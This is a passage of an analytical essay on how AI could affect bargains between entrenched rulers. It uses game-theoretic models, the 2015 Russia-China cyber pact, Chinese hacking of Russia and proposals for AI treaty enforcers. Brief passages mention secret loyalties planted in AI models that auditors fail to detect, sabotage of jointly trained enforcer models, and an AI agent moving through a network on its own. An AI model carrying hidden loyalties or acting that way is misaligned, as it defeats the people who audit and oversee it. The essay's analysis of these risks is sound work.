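Subversion also has limits. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that hackers who want more speed, damage or control over the result usually have to give up some of the other two. His evidence comes from the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In December 2015, after months inside power companies' networks, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours. NotPetya, malware that Britain and the United States blame on Russian military intelligence, spread very quickly in June 2017 and did billions of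 dollars of damage, but it also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argues that hacking tends to work less well the more important and urgent the goal. Healey objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the theory ignores several key factors. AI may since have weakened the claim about urgency, because models can now break into some networks in hours.

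In *A new and better quiet option*, Maschmeyer (2023) separates three aims of subversion: manipulating a rival, eroding its strength and overthrowing its government. He finds that hacking can achieve only erosion. That makes sense where soldiers are people, because hackers can't order them to change sides. But hackers could take over a ruler's automated army, so overthrow by hacking would become possible, though still very difficult.

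### What did Russia and China promise in 2015?

On 8 May 2015, Russia and China signed an information security agreement that some observers called a nonaggression pact for cyberspace (Korzak 2015, *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation*).

The draft that Russia's government approved about a week earlier covers far more than hacking. Its list of threats includes using technology to interfere in a country's internal affairs, and spreading information that harms its political system or its moral and cultural environment. The main promise, in Article 4, is that neither side will misuse the other's information resources or interfere with them without permission, including by computer attack, and that each will help the other protect them. An annex defines misuse as using these resources without the right to do so, which on a plain reading includes breaking into a ministry's computers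 to copy its files.

Officials are to meet about twice a year, alternating between the two countries, and either side can ask for extra meetings. They are to settle disputes by talking. The draft provides for no inspectors or penalties, and either government can leave on 90 days' notice.

The analyst Greg Austin, in The Diplomat's *Have China and Russia Agreed Not to Attack Each Other in Cyberspace* (2015), said the agreement didn't rule out all use of military hackers between China and Russia, and was more about strengthening both against the United States. Korzak thought terms such as "misuse" were vague enough to leave large loopholes. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had already made part of this promise in an earlier agreement (English text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs), when they agreed not to interfere in one another's information resources.

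Chinese spying on Russia continued. In the Jackson School of International Studies' *China Russia Cybersecurity Cooperation*, Costin Raiu of the Russian security company Kaspersky reports that attacks by Chinese-speaking groups on Russian targets rose by 300 per cent between December 2015 and February 2016. This covers only three months, and the starting number may have been small. Chinese spying on the United States was falling that winter, after a separate deal in September 2015. Washington had been preparing sanctions before that deal, whereas Moscow seems to have made no threats.

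The evidence is much stronger after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Check Point Research's *Twisted Panda* (2022) describes Chinese hackers targeting staff at Russian state defence institutes with emails about Western sanctions. *Divided We Hack* (Ferazza, Melella and colleagues, 2023) studied three Chinese groups and found no coordination with Russian hackers. It also noted that the groups sometimes went after sensitive Russian civilian and military targets. The security company Symantec reported in *Jewelbug* (2025) that another Chinese group had spent the first five months of 2025 inside a Russian IT provider's network, sending stolen data out through a Russian cloud service to avoid suspicion.

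In December 2026, Antoniuk reported in *Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus* on a campaign that Kaspersky traced back to at least April 2022. Some of the hackers' tools also turned up in attacks that exploited the update system of ViPNet, a Russian security program. Foreigners had therefore gotten in through domestic software, which Russia buys partly to keep them out.

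Moscow did not publicly address the Chinese intrusions that researchers had reported, according to OODA Loop's *China Cyber Espionage Against Russia Is Telling About Adversary Partnerships*. It did respond in private. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the leaked FSB document that calls China an enemy also describes Entente-4, a programme to curb Chinese espionage.

These reports describe spying, but none describes an attempt to weaken Putin's rule. Both governments may be keeping the part of the bargain that matters most to rulers while ignoring the rest. However, a Russian official who found the Jewelbug hackers could not have been sure they were only spying. The hackers had reached the systems on which the IT provider built its software, and could have used them to send its customers spyware or malware that destroyed their files.

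### When would restraint pay?

A simple repeated game shows what restraint requires. Suppose two rulers decide every year whether to refrain or to subvert each other, and let:

- R be what each ruler gets in a year when both refrain;
- T be what a ruler gets in a year when he subverts a rival who is refraining;
- P be what each gets in a year when both subvert;
- q be the chance in any year that the rival detects cheating;
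- δ (delta) be the weight a ruler puts on next year compared with this year, so that at δ = 0.9 he values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of the same payoff now.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose also that if either ruler detects cheating, both subvert each other from then on.

A ruler who cheats for a year gains T − R. He also runs a risk of q that he will lose R − P in every later year. One unit a year, starting next year and never ending, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

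T − R ≤ q(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

Cheating for several years pays only if cheating for one year does, so the same condition covers both.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ has to be at least 0.5 if a ruler always detects cheating (q = 1). Any reasonably patient ruler would meet that threshold. If he has only a one-in-four chance of detecting it each year (q = 0.25), δ has to be at least 0.8, and he would take four years on average to catch a persistent cheat. In the campaign that Antoniuk describes, more than two years passed before anyone publicly reported attacks in Russia with the hackers' main tool, though Russian intelligence may have known sooner.

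δ depends on how long a ruler expects to stay in power, as well as on his patience. A ruler who cares only about his own time in power, and has a one-in-ten chance of dying or losing power each year, can't have a δ above 0.9. Entrenchment raises δ because a ruler who expects to last gives more weight to the future.

### Does entrenchment remove the reason to bargain?

Entrenchment also lowers the gain from subversion, T − R, and so makes cheating less tempting, because plots against a well-protected rival rarely succeed. But for the same reason it lowers the harm of mutual subversion, R − P, which is the only punishment for cheating.

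Suppose T falls to 3.5, R stays at 3 and P rises to 2.8, with q still 0.25. The gain from cheating is now only 0.5, but the yearly punishment is only 0.2, so δ has to be at least 0.91. A ruler with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year would be slightly too impatient to refrain from cheating. Restraint would therefore be harder for these more secure rulers than for the vulnerable ones.

This result depends on the numbers chosen, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the gain to the harm. If loyal machines made every plot nine-tenths less likely to succeed and changed nothing else, the gain and the harm would both shrink by nine-tenths and the threshold would stay at 0.8. In the example, the harm shrinks by nine-tenths but the gain by only three-quarters. That could happen because a foreign intelligence service can get valuable things by breaking in even if no ruler falls, such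 as weapon designs or a chance to slow down the rival's factories.

The gain could also shrink faster than the harm. Operations take money and skilled people, so a ruler might stop running them if they rarely worked. With a gain of 0.2 and a harm of 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.62. A ruler also has much more to lose from his own fall than to gain from a rival's, since the rival's successor may be no friendlier. Even a small risk of losing everything could keep R − P fairly large.

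So entrenched rulers might well keep a bargain not to overthrow each other but break a bargain not to spy. Russia and China seem to have done roughly that. If subversion became so difficult that T fell below R, rulers would refrain from it without any bargain and would not need a cartel.

Retaliation must also be worth carrying out. Russia caught Chinese hackers but kept buying Chinese machine tools and microelectronics, probably because a break with China would have hurt it far more than the hacking did.

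### What if the accusation is false?

The cases so far have not involved anyone accusing an innocent rival. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a similar problem among firms. In its model, each member of a cartel sees the market price but not how much the others are producing. A low price may mean that a member is secretly selling more than agreed, or only that customers are buying less. The firms therefore start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, and return to the cartel after a fixed time.

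In this model, price wars break out even though no firm cheats. The firms can work out that the low price was bad luck, but they still have to start a price war, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

For rulers, a low price might be a drone that fires on the wrong target or an unexplained fault in a police database. Let f be the chance each year that something of this sort makes a ruler think his innocent rival has cheated, and let q now be the chance of an alarm in a year when the rival really does cheat. If any alarm ends restraint for good, the condition becomes

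δ ≥ (T − R) / ((1 − f)(T − R) + (q − f)(R − P)).

False alarms make restraint harder because a peace that will probably collapse anyway is less worth protecting. The table gives the lowest δ at which restraint holds when q = 0.25.

| Rulers | No false alarms | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (gain 2, harm 2) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Entrenched, spying still pays (gain 0.5, harm 0.2) | 0.91 | 0.97 | Impossible |
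| Entrenched, plots hardly pay (gain 0.2, harm 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

At f = 0.05 the peace would last twenty years on average, even if nobody cheated. Green and Porter's temporary punishments would let it resume. For the vulnerable rulers in the table, with δ = 0.95, nine years of mutual subversion after each alarm would be just enough to deter cheating, and they would be at peace a little over two-thirds of the time.

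Rulers have a harder problem than Green and Porter's firms, which all see the same price and know when a price war has begun. Usually only the targeted ruler sees signs of a plot. If he retaliates quietly for a plot his rival knows nothing about, the rival will see an unprovoked attack. Regular meetings like those in the 2015 agreement could help if rulers used them to present evidence before retaliating. But the accuser might have to reveal how he found the plot, and the other side would then avoid being caught that way again.

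A false accusation damaged a non-interference bargain in the 1920s. In a March 1921 trade agreement, Britain and Soviet Russia promised not to conduct hostile propaganda against each other. In October 1924 the *Daily Mail* published a letter, apparently from the head of the Communist International, urging British communists to prepare for revolution. A new Conservative government treated it as genuine and dropped two treaties its predecessor had negotiated with Moscow. The letter was almost certainly a forgery, probably by Russian opponents of the Bolsheviks. People found it easy to believe because Moscow really was helping British communists.

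### Would AI make cheating easier to catch?

AI could help a ruler's security service by reading every log on a network, checking software for planted flaws, and closely watching the few engineers who matter. It could also re-examine old records. American codebreakers worked on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s until 1980, and identified spies years after the messages were sent. A ruler who cheats today would have to worry that his rival's AI might find evidence of it in today's records ten years from now.

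Attackers are using AI too. TrendAI Research's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) found that hackers aligned with governments used it at more stages of their break-ins in the first half of 2026. Groups aligned with China used it to improve their attack code and to write malware. In one case, an AI agent explored and moved through a network by itself.

Finding a break-in is also easier than proving who ordered it. In May 2021 Russian officials announced that hackers had broken into several government institutions. SentinelLabs found that an early theory about the culprit was wrong, and that the malware resembled PhantomNet, a tool linked to a group of apparently Chinese origin. But according to Antoniuk, several Chinese-speaking groups use PhantomNet, so recognizing the tool isn't enough to identify the group, let alone the official who gave the order. Investigators also look for programmers'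 habits in the code, but AI could remove the traces of those habits or imitate someone else's.

AI will therefore probably help more with detecting break-ins than with identifying culprits, which could raise both q and f. That might still help. If q doubled from 0.25 to 0.50 and f doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the vulnerable rulers' threshold would fall from 0.87 to 0.77. But if q rose only to 0.30 while f rose to 0.15, no ruler would be patient enough. Loyalties planted in AI models are the worst case, because inspectors may miss them altogether and may mistake accidental misbehavior for tampering.

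### Third parties and changing power

The model has only two players, but outsiders can set them against each other, as the forgers did in 1924. *Hacking group 'NightEagle' targeting China's high-tech sector expands operations to Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes spies who used to target Chinese technology and defence organisations and have recently broken into Russian businesses as well. If Beijing and Moscow blamed each other for such a group, they could quarrel even though both had kept their word. A third great power might provoke such a quarrel on purpose. It might instead privately confirm to one ruler that the other was innocent, though he would have to question its motives.

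Rulers may not fully control their own spies. An intelligence chief who wants a bigger budget could run an operation his ruler has forbidden, or exaggerate a foreign plot.

The model also assumes that a victim can still retaliate after an attack. A ruler who took over all of his rival's automated forces in one operation would not have to fear retaliation. Detection would then matter only if it came in time to stop the attack. A careful ruler would split his forces between separate systems anyway, which makes a complete takeover less likely and the threat of retaliation more believable.

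Finally, the payoffs are the same for both rulers and never change. In reality each ruler has his own threshold for restraint, and restraint fails if either ruler falls below his. The safer ruler may be the one who breaks the bargain, because he has less to fear from mutual subversion. A ruler who expects to be much stronger in three years also has less to fear from retaliation after that, so his rival may move against him before then.

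## Would unequal AI progress break the bargain?

If one country's AI improves faster than another's, its ruler may soon be able to demand more than the bargain gave him, or to get rid of his rival.

### Why would a weaker ruler strike first?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states with sensible leaders fight anyway. One of his answers is that nobody can hold a rising state to today's terms once it is stronger. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that this problem can lead to war when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

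Suppose two equally strong rulers are competing over something worth 100 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it for good. If they fight now, each can expect 40 a year, half of the remaining 80. If they wait and one ruler's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, he can demand 64 a year, because he could expect that much from fighting. His rival would keep only 36, so a patient rival does better to fight now. If the chance rises only to 70 per cent, the stronger ruler can demand 56, and his rival prefers peace because he keeps 44.

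More generally, let d be the share that fighting destroys and Δ the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. A very patient ruler prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, that means a rise of more than 25 percentage points. If fighting would destroy half the prize or more, no rise is large enough. If it would destroy only 5 per cent, a rise of just over 5 points is enough. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, while sabotaging a data centre or paying for a coup would destroy very little. A weaker ruler with nuclear-armed rivals therefore seems more likely to try preventive subversion than preventive war. But the model assumes that an attack settles the contest permanently, and one act of sabotage rarely does.

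The bargain can break even if neither ruler is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. An entrenched ruler might fear, for example, that in three years his rival could dictate who succeeds him. German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon points out that nobody could have enforced the promise. He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

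The threat of retaliation held the non-interference bargain together in the repeated game above, but Fearon also describes a case in which it is useless. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live, the threat doesn't deter them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the first country to build it alone would gain a decisive lead. That country could then ignore every promise it had made. The estimate is a guess, but rulers would have to act on such guesses.

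### What would an early deal be worth?

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a deal between the United States and China. It assumes that one of them will control nearly all future resources unless they agree to share, and that both hold the same view of each side's odds of winning. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

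At even odds, the expected utility of racing is

½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

and 2 is the logarithm of 100. Each side would therefore be as happy with a certain 100 units as with the gamble. An even split would give each of them 5,000, fifty times as much.

If one side's chance of winning is p, racing is worth 10⁴ᵖ units to that side and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ to the other. The table shows the least each side would accept.

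| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Does an even split still suit the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | about 6,300 | about 1.6 | No |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 1.1 | No |

The leader prefers an even split until its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent, so an even split suits both sides while each has a chance between about 8 and 92 per cent. At 95 per cent they could still agree on an uneven split, since the weaker side would accept about 2 units. But the leader would no longer want to honour an even split it had signed when its rival's odds were better.

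Forethought uses the same figures to argue for making a deal early. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its minimum. At even odds, the gain is 9,800 units. If news is about to make one side a 90 per cent favourite, and nobody knows which, the gain will fall to about 6,000 units once the news arrives, whichever side it is. On average, both sides therefore lose by waiting. A side that is already ahead may want to hold out, but *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that the weaker side could offer it a larger share to sign now.

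This is a good argument for signing early, but it doesn't make the agreement binding. The same news could push one side past 92 per cent the day after they sign.

The 92 per cent figure also depends on how much the rulers dislike risk. If they were less cautious and valued resources by their square root, the leader would want to break an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70 per cent. A ruler who valued every unit equally would want to break it as soon as he was ahead. Caplan's cautious opportunists may be close to the logarithmic case, since a ruler who already has everything he can use has little reason to gamble it. A ruler who wanted to spread an ideology across the world might value the last unit almost as much as the first.

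### Do nuclear weapons rule out total victory?

In Forethought's model, the loser gets almost nothing. Fearon disputes this kind of assumption in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Like Caplan, he notes that nuclear weapons keep even North Korea safe from invasion, and he expects this protection to survive advanced AI. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment, using thousands of parts it could never test together. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

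If Fearon is right, the loser keeps more and the winner gets less, so both rulers have less reason to share. Suppose that nuclear weapons let the loser keep 1,000 of the 10,000 units. At even odds, racing would then be worth 3,000 units to each side instead of 100, and the leader would want to break an even split once its chance of winning passed about 73 per cent.

Nuclear weapons also protect a country better than they protect its ruler. Fearon imagines AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the missiles, and he is not sure what anyone could do about it. A foreign intelligence service could attempt something similar by ordinary means, such as recruiting the ruler's engineers. If it installed a friendlier ruler, he would take control of the missiles too. An entrenched ruler could therefore still suffer total defeat without an invasion.

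Rulers may also act on false beliefs. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A ruler who believed his rival would soon be able to disarm him might attack first, even if that were impossible.

### Can two rulers divide survival?

Two governments can divide money, territory or computing power in any proportion, but they can't divide a ruler's life. Some scholars think disputes over things that can't be divided lead to war. Powell disagrees. If each side has an even chance of winning a war over something, both would do better to toss a coin for it, which gives them the same odds without the destruction. But the loser of the toss could still fight, and a ruler who lost his throne that way would try to.

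Both rulers can stay in power, so they don't need to toss a coin for it. Each governs a different country, and they can compete over oil, chips or orbits while leaving each other in office. This makes survival easier to bargain over than Forethought's 10,000 units, where one side can get more only if the other gets less.

Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power. If he has a 95 per cent chance of winning an AI race and would lose everything if he lost, he should keep the bargain as long as he thinks the chance that it will fail and ruin him is below 5 per cent. If his chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, that risk must be below 1 per cent. Even without greed, he might break the bargain for fear that a rival he left in place would overtake him later.

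Under the model, a ruler whose side had fallen far behind might also settle for a guarantee of very little, perhaps only a palace and a title. In 1801 the East India Company, which was then conquering India, made such an arrangement with the nawab of Awadh. He gave up about half his territory and most of his army, and the Company guaranteed him the rest. His successors kept their throne for more than fifty years and caused the Company little trouble. The Company annexed Awadh anyway in 1856, saying that the ruler governed badly.

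### Could a treaty keep up with shifting power?

The two governments could try to keep the balance of power from shifting by agreeing to expand their AI and armed forces at matching speeds, with each retaliating against small violations before they grew large. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* says this works only if rulers are patient, growth is so balanced that no single violation is decisive, and each side can observe the other's strength. Under their nuclear arms treaties, Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and inspectors to do this.

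AI is much harder to observe than missiles. Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what it is running. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests tracking chips instead. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and few companies make the best ones, so inspectors could ask each government to account for how its large clusters had been used, and try to keep the amount of unexplained computing small. This seems feasible for the largest systems, although better algorithms would steadily increase what a hidden cluster could do. Inspections would also bring foreign experts close to the machines that keep a ruler in power, which he has good reason to avoid. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same volume that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military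 secrets.

The governments could also agree to stay vulnerable to each other. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, so that each side would expect devastating retaliation if it attacked. A similar AI treaty would let each side keep some means of disabling the other's systems. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Russia has since worked on weapons that missile defences can't stop, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo.

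Another remedy is to change the terms as power shifts. Forethought gives the example of a deal that covers resources useful within 20 years and commits both sides to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica would be worth. But planned renegotiation also gives both sides a reason to race beforehand, because whichever is stronger by then will get better terms.

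By Powell's condition, frequent reviews would help if AI progress were gradual. The shift between one review and the next would be small, and the weaker ruler would do better to give up a little each time than to fight. He might end up like the nawab, but war or subversion would never look like the better choice along the way. If AI leapt ahead suddenly between two reviews, the arrangement would fail.

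The rising power could also give away some of its new strength. Eighteenth-century governments called this compensation, and Russia, Prussia and Austria practised it in 1772, when each took part of Poland so that none gained too much. Fearon notes that such a transfer can be in the rising state's interest if it prevents an attack. A leader in AI could sell its rival chips or share a model for the same reason, but it would have to be confident that the rival would not use them to overtake it. The American government has instead chosen to restrict China's access to chips.

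### Could AI systems enforce the treaty?

A government could give an AI system the authority to retaliate automatically if the other side broke the treaty. The idea resembles the Soviet Dead Hand, which would have let a few officers in a bunker order a nuclear attack after the leadership was dead. Forethought imagines a subtler system that would answer a small violation with a small punishment. A government could also install a system that would damage its own country if its ruler broke the treaty.

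Automatic retaliation directly addresses the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks early because everyone knows it will give in later. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, it wouldn't need to attack now. But each side would have to be sure that the other's machine worked as described, and a ruler could secretly build in an exception for himself. False alarms would also be more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the report was false. A machine that no one could overrule would have had to detect the error without human help.

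The most ambitious proposal is an enforcer that the rivals build together. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that governments with serious disagreements could design AI systems around a compromise and then arm those systems to uphold it. The paper calls this speculative. Forethought's later paper describes an impartial, AI-controlled military strong enough to stop either side from breaking the deal. Governments have never trusted a world police force, because capturing it would be worth almost any risk. An enforcer whose motives both sides had designed and could check might be harder to capture.

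Optimists compare an AI that enforces treaties to the institutions that already enforce agreements within states. Two strangers can sign a contract because a court will punish whoever breaks it, and the American states once handed much of their military power to a federal government. Rival AI systems might train the enforcer jointly, inspect each other's workings and share custody of the finished model. Even without trusting it completely, rulers might accept it if they preferred it to a war, or to waiting while a rival pulled decisively ahead. By then they might also be relying on AI to run their armies, so taking its advice about a treaty might not seem strange.

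Sceptics reply that looking inside a model does not reliably show how it will behave, and that one side could sabotage the joint training. Any tool for checking the enforcer would itself need checking. The audits described earlier support them, since outside auditors almost never found a secret loyalty by questioning a model. But checking the training data worked much better, and joint training would give both sides that data. Another objection is that fear of losing could drive one side to attack before a trustworthy enforcer existed. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI improves treaties faster than weapons, and nobody knows whether it will.

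If the enforcer worked, it would uphold whatever division of power existed when the rulers built it. If it answered to the rulers rather than to their countries, it could protect them from each other and from everyone else. The arrangement would also stop being a cartel in the sense used so far, because its members could no longer leave. It would be closer to a world government in which a few rulers held fixed shares of power.

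Better knowledge of each other's intentions would help less. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* mentions lie detection, which might show whether a leader intends to keep a treaty. But a ruler could pass the test honestly and change his mind once he became stronger, and his heir would not have promised anything.

Merging institutions would discourage betrayal by giving each side more to lose. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel under a joint authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. Members of the European Union later shared a trade policy and, in many cases, a currency. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop their most advanced AI together. Two entrenched rulers might merge chip factories or scientific research, but they would be unlikely to merge police or armies.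 Dependence would also have to be mutual. Brundage suggests that governments could make access to chips conditional on good behaviour, with a remote switch to turn the chips off if a country broke the rules. If a ruler's army ran on those chips, whoever held the switch could disable it, and would therefore be a greater danger to that ruler than any protester.

All these remedies would take time to negotiate. The first nuclear arms talks between Washington and Moscow lasted two and a half years, even though each side could photograph the other's missiles.

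### How far ahead is the United States?

The current gap is small enough for both sides to imagine winning. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, *The New York Times*, 23 September 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. Its clearest advantage is its supply of chips.

Other estimates suggest that China has been catching up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence calculations that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, though the Chinese state owns that newspaper. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks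 of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

By the end of November, the forecasts for China had worsened. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

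These numbers measure different things. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink on any test that both countries' models have nearly mastered, even if one side is still well ahead on harder work. The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones on 17 tests. It put the downloadable models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. None of these comparisons includes models that laboratories have not released.

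Two rulers with such evidence could easily disagree about who would win. But in Forethought's model, an even split remains possible unless at least one side thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. That threshold would be lower for rulers who were less afraid of losing.

They would also find it hard to correct each other's mistakes. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought he had an even chance if he attacked at once. Japan offered compromises, which Russia rejected. Fearon explains that the Japanese could not show why they were stronger than they looked without revealing their plans. A government with a secret way into its rival's command network would face the same problem.

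### Why could a few months matter more later?

A six-month lead is a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of useful work a country's AI can do doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every year, the AI of a country six months ahead can do about 1.4 times as much as its rival's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's AI can do four times as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as much.

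Successive models can already differ a great deal, as they did in Irregular's hacking tests. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that shifts of power and wars come largely from technological progress and social processes, both of which faster thinking would speed up. If both sped up as much as thinking did, many such upheavals could happen in a single year. That danger could also push rulers towards an agreement, because those who wanted to stay safe for even a normal lifetime might first have to make the world much more stable.

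A lead in models takes time to become a lead in weapons. Factories have to build the drones, and armies have to learn to use them, so a rival may catch up before the leader can use his advantage. Fearon expects these delays to remain. They protect a ruler from invasion much better than from subversion, because a better hacking model can be used the day it is finished. A gap of months could therefore matter sooner to rulers who mainly fear that someone will take over their machines than to generals planning a war.

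Experts disagree about whether a fast AI race is more dangerous than a slow one. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period when nobody knows how strong anyone's AI is, so a fast and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes governments and companies careless. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which entrenched rulers would be especially reluctant to allow.

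Chip controls could make the problem worse by giving both rulers a reason to hurry. If Beijing expects its lag to grow from six months to nine, it has a motive to act while it is still close. If Washington expects Chinese factories to learn to make equally good chips within a few years, it has a motive to act before the controls stop working. Each could then see itself as the declining power and believe that waiting was the greater risk.

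## Do autocracies keep their bargains with one another?

Bargains between autocrats have often failed for reasons that had little to do with a shift in power. Both rulers may want the same province, for example, or one may die and be succeeded by someone who opposes the agreement. Political scientists have compared many thousands of pairs of governments to see which kinds fight and which cooperate. Their most consistent finding is that dictatorships run by an established party get on better with one another than dictatorships run by one man do.

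### Are party dictatorships more peaceful?

The main difference between these types is whether anyone inside the regime can remove the leader. In a party dictatorship, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, senior officials don't owe their jobs to the leader alone and can replace him if they act together. In a personal dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the leader controls the secret police and the top appointments, so his officials can't safely plot against him. Many studies treat military regimes, where senior officers share power, as a third type.

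*Dictatorial Peace?* (Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry, 2002) examined whether dictatorships, like democracies, avoid war with each other. It found that no two personal dictatorships and no two military regimes had gone to war with each other since 1945, while party dictatorships had. But wars are rare, and many personal dictators have ruled small countries far apart. Militarised disputes are more common, because they include threats and displays of force. Pairs of party dictatorships had fewer of these disputes than mixed pairs of governments did, while pairs of personal dictatorships had no fewer. *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists* (Peceny and Beer, 2003) added that party dictatorships were significantly less likely to start disputes with personal ones.

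Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, tested the idea on 807,078 observations, each covering one country's conduct towards another in a single year between 1945 and 2010. He scored each ruling party on features such as its local branches and whether the party or the leader decided promotions, then sorted autocracies into thirds by score. He also controlled for distance, relative strength, alliances and the time since the last dispute. In his first comparison, two autocracies with strong parties were 44 per cent less likely than a mixed pair to get into a dispute, nearly as large a reduction as he found for two democracies.

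The mixed pairs in that comparison included democracies paired with strong-party autocracies, and these pairs quarrel unusually often. When Perry counted them separately, the advantage of strong-party pairs shrank and could have been due to chance. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

| Pair of governments | Chance of a dispute, compared with all mixed pairs | Compared with mixed pairs of autocracies only |
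|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 52% lower | 38% lower |
| Two strong-party autocracies | 44% lower | 26% lower (could be chance) |
| Two weak-party autocracies | 31% higher (could be chance) | 62% higher |
| A democracy and a strong-party autocracy | Counted among the mixed pairs | 61% higher |

The common finding still holds, but more weakly. Even in the last column, two strong-party autocracies were less than half as likely to get into a dispute as two weak-party ones. But part of the apparent peace among party dictatorships reflected friction between such dictatorships and democracies, the pairing that China and the United States form today.

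### Can a dictator make a believable threat?

Rulers also need to make believable threats, because a non-interference bargain depends on fear of retaliation. The political scientist Jessica Weeks reasoned that a leader who could lose his job for bluffing will bluff less, so his opponents should take him more seriously. Using data on 1,582 militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999, and allowing for military strength and other differences, she estimated that countries responded with force about 27 per cent of the time when threatened by a democracy or a party dictatorship, and 48 per cent of the time when threatened by a personal dictatorship. This suggests that foreign governments often thought those dictators were bluffing.

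In later work, which Perry summarises, Weeks found that civilian regimes whose insiders could restrain the leader were also the most peaceful autocracies. Military regimes were more warlike, but armies tend to take power in countries with threatened borders, so threats from neighbours may partly explain the difference.

### Who cooperates, and who complies?

A government can avoid fighting a rival without promising it anything, so studies of cooperation come closer to the question. Perry reports that a 2014 study by Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that two party dictatorships were 45 per cent more likely to cooperate with each other than two democracies were, while a party dictatorship and a personal one cooperated much less.

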